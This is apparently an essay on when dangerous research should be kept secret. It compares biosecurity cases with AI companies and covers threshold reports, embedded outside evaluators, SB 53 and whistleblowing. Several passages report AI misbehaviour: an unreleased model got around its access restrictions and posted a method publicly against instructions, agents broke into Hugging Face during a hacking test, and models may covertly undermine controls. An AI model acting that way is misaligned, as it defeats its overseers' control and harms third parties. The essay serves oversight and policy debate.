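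The team withheld the sequence because it believed that nothing worked against the toxin, but outsiders needed the sequence to question that belief. Anyone who compared it with the known toxins would have noticed the resemblance and had a reason to try more antitoxins, though they would also have needed the toxin itself to test them. A cryptographic proof, like the one Google later used for its quantum circuits, would not have helped, because a program cannot calculate whether an antitoxin protects a living animal. The team could have asked a second laboratory to repeat the tests in confidence before announcing that there was no treatment.

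Given what the team knew in 2013, withholding the sequence for a time was reasonable, because a false alarm does less harm than a published recipe for an untreatable poison. But if a company announced a hacking method that could defeat every existing defence and showed it to nobody, defenders would be unable to check the claim, as readers of that paper were, and might spend months replacing defences that already worked.

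### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Two years later it created Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian drugs and biotechnology organisation but developed biological weapons. Biopreparat employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people in research institutes and factories, some of which could also make ordinary products. Of the organisations described so far, it came closest to hiding what it studied as well as what it found.

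In April 1979, however, anthrax spores escaped in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, but many people in the West took the outbreak as evidence of a weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described a programme ten times as large as Western governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second in command, confirmed Pasechnik's account after leaving for the United States in 1992.

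Grimes's formula gives a secret shared by 30,000 people only an 18 per cent chance of lasting the 15 years from 1974 to 1989, even with his lowest estimate of how often people talk. Many of Biopreparat's employees probably did not know what their work was for, which would raise that chance. The Soviet state also had ways of preventing leaks that were not available in Grimes's American examples. Its scientists could not emigrate freely, and they needed permission to travel or meet foreigners. They had no competitor to take their skills to. Anyone who talked risked a long prison sentence or worse, and no Soviet newspaper would have printed the story.

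An AI company has none of these powers. Its researchers can leave for a competitor, reporters can ring its staff at home, and it can usually only dismiss or sue someone who talks. It can copy only the less brutal Soviet methods: dividing the work so that few people understand all of it, and placing it among projects with an innocent purpose. Commercial secrecy already gives AI companies the second kind of cover. A government that took over the research could add security clearances and prison sentences, though a democratic one would struggle to stop its scientists from travelling.

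The Soviet system lost control of its secret when just one well-informed director got to Paris. MIRI and Conjecture hoped their secrecy would protect the public from a hazard. Soviet secrecy instead let a government build weapons it had promised not to build, and it misled people, including those of Sverdlovsk.

### A warning about bacteria that nobody has made

Many of the molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, have a handedness, like gloves. Chemists can make some of them in the opposite form, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these reversed molecules. No one has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants and spread irreversibly. Several of the scientists had earlier worked towards mirror life.

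They wanted researchers to abandon the goal, and funders to stop paying for it, while it was still out of reach. Silence could not have achieved this, because other scientists were openly pursuing mirror life as an interesting challenge. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives two reasons why acting early should be easier than it was with nuclear weapons. Mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, whereas nuclear weapons technology was already in use when experts raised the alarm. Most accounts also find little benefit in mirror bacteria, while the bomb gave its owners power over other countries. Waiting would make an agreement harder, because further progress could lower the cost of making mirror bacteria and let more people try, as United Nations University points out.

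The objection to a warning is that it also tells malicious people where to look, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In a 1999 memo, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his organisation had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Holtcamp notes that al-Qaeda appears to have tried and failed to obtain the means to make a biological weapon in the early 2000s.

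A terrorist who reads about mirror bacteria today is even further from being able to make them than the few laboratories that might have done so first. Most of the scientists in those laboratories would probably stop if the argument convinced them. For the near future, then, the warning reached the people who most needed to hear it and gave little practical help to anyone who wanted to cause harm. That could change, because the warning will still be in print in 2040, when the work may be much cheaper. Anyone looking for a catastrophic weapon will then find a warning about mirror bacteria endorsed by Nobel laureates. Publicity was worth the risk only if governments use the intervening years to make mirror bacteria hard to build.

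Scientists responded quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it was safe. Some signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Scientists met again in Paris in June and in Manchester later that year. According to ECOticias, they agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous but were still debating what to do about earlier stages of the research.

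Governments have moved more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's research funding agency only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in the article, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed.

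In February 2026, WHO (2026) wrote that scientists had begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria. This and the signatories' apparently opposite statement could both be true, because a laboratory might be building mirror versions of a bacterium's components for use in medicine without intending to make the bacterium. The earlier stages are so hard to regulate because the same work can serve either purpose. The signatories were also careful to claim only what they knew, since a group that had carried on in secret would not have told them.

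### How far the comparison with AI goes

Of the four cases, the danger of mirror bacteria was the easiest to disclose safely, because the scientists had no recipe to leak and could describe the danger in full. It was harder to disclose Fouchier's result while withholding the details, because hundreds of people had good reasons to want what the board hoped to hide. The details of the toxin were withheld for a time, but outsiders could not judge the claim without them. An AI company would be in the same position as the mirror-life scientists only before it ran its experiments. It could warn that a fiftyfold fall in the cost of network intrusion would be dangerous, and if it did so before looking for one, nobody could infer that it had found one.

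Biology gives less guidance on how much harm a leaked recipe would do. A person who obtained Fouchier's methods would still have needed live virus, a secure laboratory and a skilled team. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, and failed. A finished AI program takes far less skill to run, and a customer can rent the computers for it within minutes. Redaction would be one of several obstacles for a small group trying to make a virus, but it might be the main obstacle for a group trying to use the cheaper training method.

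Research on AI training also involves more groups. In 2012 the signatures of 39 researchers were enough to pause a whole line of biological research for a year, because few laboratories could do the work and most of their leaders knew one another. Thousands of people at competing companies work on making AI training cheaper, and anyone who broke a pause could profit enormously. Fouchier's laboratory needed a Dutch permit for its experiments and American inspectors visited it every three years, whereas a company can try a new kind of training data without permission or inspection.

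American officials also had some control over the flu researchers because they paid for the work. Epstein notes that the policies that followed the H5N1 dispute have all applied only to government-funded research, and that extending them to private research would take new regulations or a new law. Private investors and customers pay for most of the work at the leading AI companies. Those companies also lose less by staying quiet than a virologist, whose career depends on publishing. An AI company can therefore keep a dangerous result to itself more easily than Fouchier could have, and officials have fewer chances to learn of it.

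## What an AI company can truthfully and usefully say

An AI company has to say something when people ask, however much it can keep from officials. The laboratory whose method makes hacking tools fifty times cheaper to produce could give the journalist at least seven answers.

| Answer | Is it true? | What a rival learns | What the public can do with it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | No | Nothing, if it believes the denial | Relax, wrongly | Nobody, until someone talks |
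| Silence | It makes no claim | More, if the company usually answers | Nothing | There is nothing to check |
| Standing refusal | Yes, if the company always refuses | Almost nothing | Very little | Anyone who reads its past answers |
| Description of its secrecy policy | Yes, if staff follow it | That the company expects dangerous results | Criticise the procedure | Staff and auditors |
| Threshold report | Yes, if the tests are good | That a system at this level exists | Prepare defences | Outside testers with access |
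| Confidential report with a public summary | Yes, if the reviewer is right | Whatever the summary gives away | Act on it, if they trust the reviewer | The reviewer |
| Full disclosure | Yes | Everything | Build defences, or misuse it | Anyone with enough computing power |

A denial protects the secret as long as people believe it. But one talkative employee can expose the lie, and the company will then struggle to reassure people about anything, even when it is telling the truth.

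An AI company can avoid lying about dangerous research by staying silent or by consistently refusing to comment under a rule it announced in advance. Such a refusal reveals less than unexplained silence, but neither helps a hospital decide whether to replace its old software this year.

A description of the policy is slightly more useful. MIRI and Conjecture both said publicly that they withheld results, and roughly how. A company could also say who decides that a result is too dangerous to publish, whether anyone outside reviews the decision, and when the company will reconsider it. Readers can criticise such a procedure without knowing the results, but the hospital still doesn't know whether to expect cheaper attacks.

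### OpenAI's reports on Astra

In a threshold report, a company tells the public whether a system has passed a defined level of dangerous capability, without giving the details. The company has to define the level beforehand, or it could change the level to suit its results. OpenAI has published such levels since December 2023 in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

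On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on 1 September and gave some of the evidence. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system, or describe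 any of the new flaws.

Anyone who runs a network could use this information without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model. Competitors probably gained little from it. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and OpenAI had treated its own models as High, the level below Critical, since February, so rivals already expected something like Astra. The most useful detail for them may have been that Astra wrote its attacks with far fewer tokens (the units of text a model produces) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

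The wording of the August statement let OpenAI warn people 25 days before it was sure. As long as the tests leave real doubt, a company can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical, whether or not the model later turns out to be. Readers will take the phrase less seriously if companies use it for every new model. If only one in ten such warnings were confirmed, readers would be right to give the next one a 10 per cent chance of being confirmed.

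OpenAI judged its own model, and a company that sells security tools may benefit from a reputation for building powerful ones. But the finding also had drawbacks for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused some training for two weeks, partly because of Astra, and new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks for publicity alone, though outsiders could not observe the pause. The two V8 flaws will be better evidence, because OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can judge them independently.

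A report of this kind could miss the method in the example entirely, because OpenAI's threshold measures what a model can do and the laboratory has discovered a cheaper way to build such a model. If the laboratory never trained a large model with the method, it would have nothing to report. It could set a threshold for cost and promise to announce any result that makes a Critical model at least ten times cheaper to build. The announcement would hide the true figure of fifty and the role of the training data, but rivals would learn from it that a large saving exists, which is the fact the laboratory most wants to hide. Threshold reports therefore work much better for capabilities that competitors already expect than for surprising methods.

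### A disclosure that came after the decision

OpenAI published its August warning within a day of reaching its conclusion, but it had taken longer to disclose a different problem earlier in the summer. In May it announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same model had got around restrictions on what it could do and reach during limited internal use. OpenAI had paused the model, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before it told the public.

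In its unusually frank July account, OpenAI described particular failures and admitted that its existing tests had missed them. Other developers could then look for similar behaviour in their own models. But OpenAI had already switched the model back on, so nobody outside the company could argue about whether it should. The public had known for two months that the model existed and what it had achieved in mathematics, but not that it had misbehaved.

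According to a footnote, OpenAI asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only on an internal messaging system. The model found a better way to adjust the training as it went along and posted it on a public website. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries, the last of which needed 2,890 steps, credited the method. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, a rival AI model, produced one of them. The method was harmless and anyone in this small contest could test an idea cheaply, so a method for training large models would spread more slowly. Even so, removing the post did not stop the method from spreading once a few competent people had read it.

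### Letting outsiders read the secrets

A company can let a few outsiders examine what it won't publish and let them report what they conclude. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already done this on a modest scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information about the AI systems they used internally and allowed it more editorial independence than in earlier reviews.

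Interest grew after July, when OpenAI's AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testers who see only a finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wanted outsiders to have the same access as employees. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring such evaluators into his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised them "employee-like access".

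Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about training, was commercially sensitive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed.

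OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. It chose METR, Apollo and two other organisations.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
- Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
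- Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that it will also publish what it learns.

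Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the teams' members as well. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the company had voluntarily chosen credible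 partners but had not kept Altman's promise. That seems fair, since the published terms give assessors less access than an employee has.

Apollo's contract also lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it heard from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which will draw attention to the unconfirmed information, as any other refusal to comment would.

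The notes about removed material have the same weakness. If an evaluator writes that it removed a passage on the cost of training models that can hack, the note reveals the subject and strongly suggests a result. An evaluator could avoid this by listing the same broad categories in every report and stating that it may have removed material from any of them. The public would learn less about each removal, but an evaluator with full access could still say whether it thought the company's secrecy was justified overall.

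Employees may be too worried to tell evaluators much. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, said in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, evaluators learn less from employees who fear that talking to them could end their careers.

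### What the law requires

Companies aren't entirely free to choose among the seven answers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies most of its duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that defines the levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways such as an unsupervised cyberattack, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

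When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of these risks, their results and the role of outside evaluators. California thus requires a kind of threshold report at release. Normally every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and journalists cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

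The law lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify" the redaction. They must also keep the full text for five years. A company could argue that even naming the subject would be dangerous, and tell readers only that it had removed something for public safety.

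SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, or about how the company manages that risk. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A flat denial to the journalist could therefore be illegal if it misled people about such a risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

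One objection to this ban on misleading statements, raised in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that it encourages companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk, since saying nothing cannot mislead anyone. The law limits this problem by requiring some statements and protecting honest mistakes. But it does nothing to encourage voluntary statements, such as OpenAI's August warning, which came before any release.

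The whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, the company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The section does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It also might not cover the engineer who discovered the cheaper method, whose job is training models, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

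SB 53 may not cover the discovery itself. Its publishing and reporting duties apply to models and incidents, and a method the laboratory has written down but not used is neither.

The European Union's AI Act also relies heavily on confidential reporting. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Once the model is on the European market, the company must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and give officials technical documentation on request. Officials must protect trade secrets. The Act largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market, so it might also fail to cover an unused method. But it requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models. If the laboratory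 sold a model trained on its unusual kind of data, even a generally worded summary could give a rival a clue.

In American securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 also forbids false statements of material fact in connection with a sale of shares, as well as leaving out a material fact when the omission makes other statements misleading. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the ban on omissions covers half-truths but not pure silence. It likened silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

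The laboratory could therefore refuse to discuss its unpublished methods with investors. But it would take a risk if it told them that only the richest companies could build tools for breaking into networks when it knew its own discovery had made this untrue. A company that offers shares to the public must also describe its material risks in a prospectus, so staying silent there is riskier.

### Does secrecy keep out the right people?

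Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against keeping the most capable systems secret. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies typically announce a major new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and he expects them to wait longer once AI can do most of their research. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the systems were trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They might hand control to systems that only appeared to share their goals, and even if they judged well, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

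Kokotajlo compares secret AI projects to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Soviet spies reported on it anyway, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than most American legislators did. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about secret AI projects in the same way. On this view, secrecy mainly keeps information from the people who could hold the project to account.

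He would still keep model weights from terrorists. Companies would publish their best internal systems' scores on capability tests and explain publicly why they think those systems are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models, and employees could criticise the safety arguments without asking permission. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the systems.

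The main reply is that AI companies also have rivals besides foreign governments. American companies and the makers of open models probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they would learn more from an announcement. It could show them a promising direction and help them persuade investors to fund it. Kokotajlo himself used to worry that announcements would make competitors race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless.

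Defenders of openness add that people in the industry already mostly know what is going on, while the public can dismiss rumours as hype. A rule that applied to every company would also spare the careful ones from disclosing alone. But it might still hurt them most if they guard their research better, because they would have more to lose from compulsory disclosure and their less careful competitors would have more to gain.

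How much an announcement speeds up rivals depends on what it contains, and the two sides are partly discussing different kinds of information. Most of Kokotajlo's proposals concern what systems can do and whether they are safe. Rivals already aiming for the same capability learn little from hearing that someone has reached it, as with Astra. He assumes that they are already moving as fast as they can, but this is much less reassuring when the method is unexpected, because news of it could still change where they look. His case is therefore strong for reporting the capabilities of internal models but weak for announcing the laboratory's method.

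### Secrets that turn out to be wrong

The argument so far depends on the laboratory being right about what it has found. Some critics within AI safety research think that strong norms of secrecy often lead researchers to misjudge their own findings. A researcher who believes an idea is too dangerous to share gets no criticism of it, and may also skip a thorough literature search and never learn that somebody published the idea years ago and found that it barely worked. A reputation for knowing dangerous things also brings status, and nobody can show that a claim is exaggerated without seeing the secret work.

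Suppose a laboratory considers 100 ideas that would be dangerous if they worked, and five of them do. Its internal tests flag 90 per cent of the working ideas but also 10 per cent of the others. It will flag about 14 ideas, and only a third of those will be real hazards. If an outside reviewer with equally good tests re-examined the 14 and kept only those flagged again, about five would remain, and roughly four of them would be real hazards.

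That improvement depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the laboratory. A reviewer who reads the laboratory's data and accepts its assumptions may confirm its errors. Limited time makes this more likely. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they relied heavily on AI programs to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the programs' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

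Secrecy can also shield decisions from criticism. A chief executive who says that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share is hard to argue with, and could use the same excuse to hide an embarrassing safety test. Confidential review can help a great deal, because an evaluator who has read the reasons can say publicly that they are poor, or that the company has called something dangerous when it is merely inconvenient.

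Confidential review cannot supply the large number of critics that Kokotajlo wants. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Adding reviewers also makes a leak more likely. Conjecture's calculation assumes 30 people who each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret. Adding six equally discreet evaluators would raise the chance of a leak from 26 to 30 per cent, which seems an acceptable increase for a second opinion.

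Evaluators also need the power to change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The public also has to trust the evaluators, which is harder when the company selects them, sets the terms and may pay for the work. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November without waiting for evaluators' reports, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce documents that evaluators working at its invitation may never see.

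### An answer for the journalist

The laboratory could tell the journalist that it never says whether unpublished research has made a dangerous capability cheaper. It could add that it reports publicly when any of its models, including internal ones, reaches a defined level of danger. It could also say that an outside evaluator can read all its research and publishes an opinion twice a year on whether the laboratory's secrecy is justified. All of this can be true whether or not the laboratory has the fifty-times-cheaper method. If it adopted these rules before the discovery and has kept to them, a rival learns almost nothing from the reply.

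The journalist's readers would know whom to hold responsible, but not that attacks may soon become much cheaper. The laboratory could help them by advising network owners to plan for attack costs to fall rapidly, citing only published trends. It would have to give this advice on a fixed schedule and not strengthen it after the discovery, because a sudden change of tone would reveal as much as an announcement. The advice would then be less urgent than the laboratory knows it should be.
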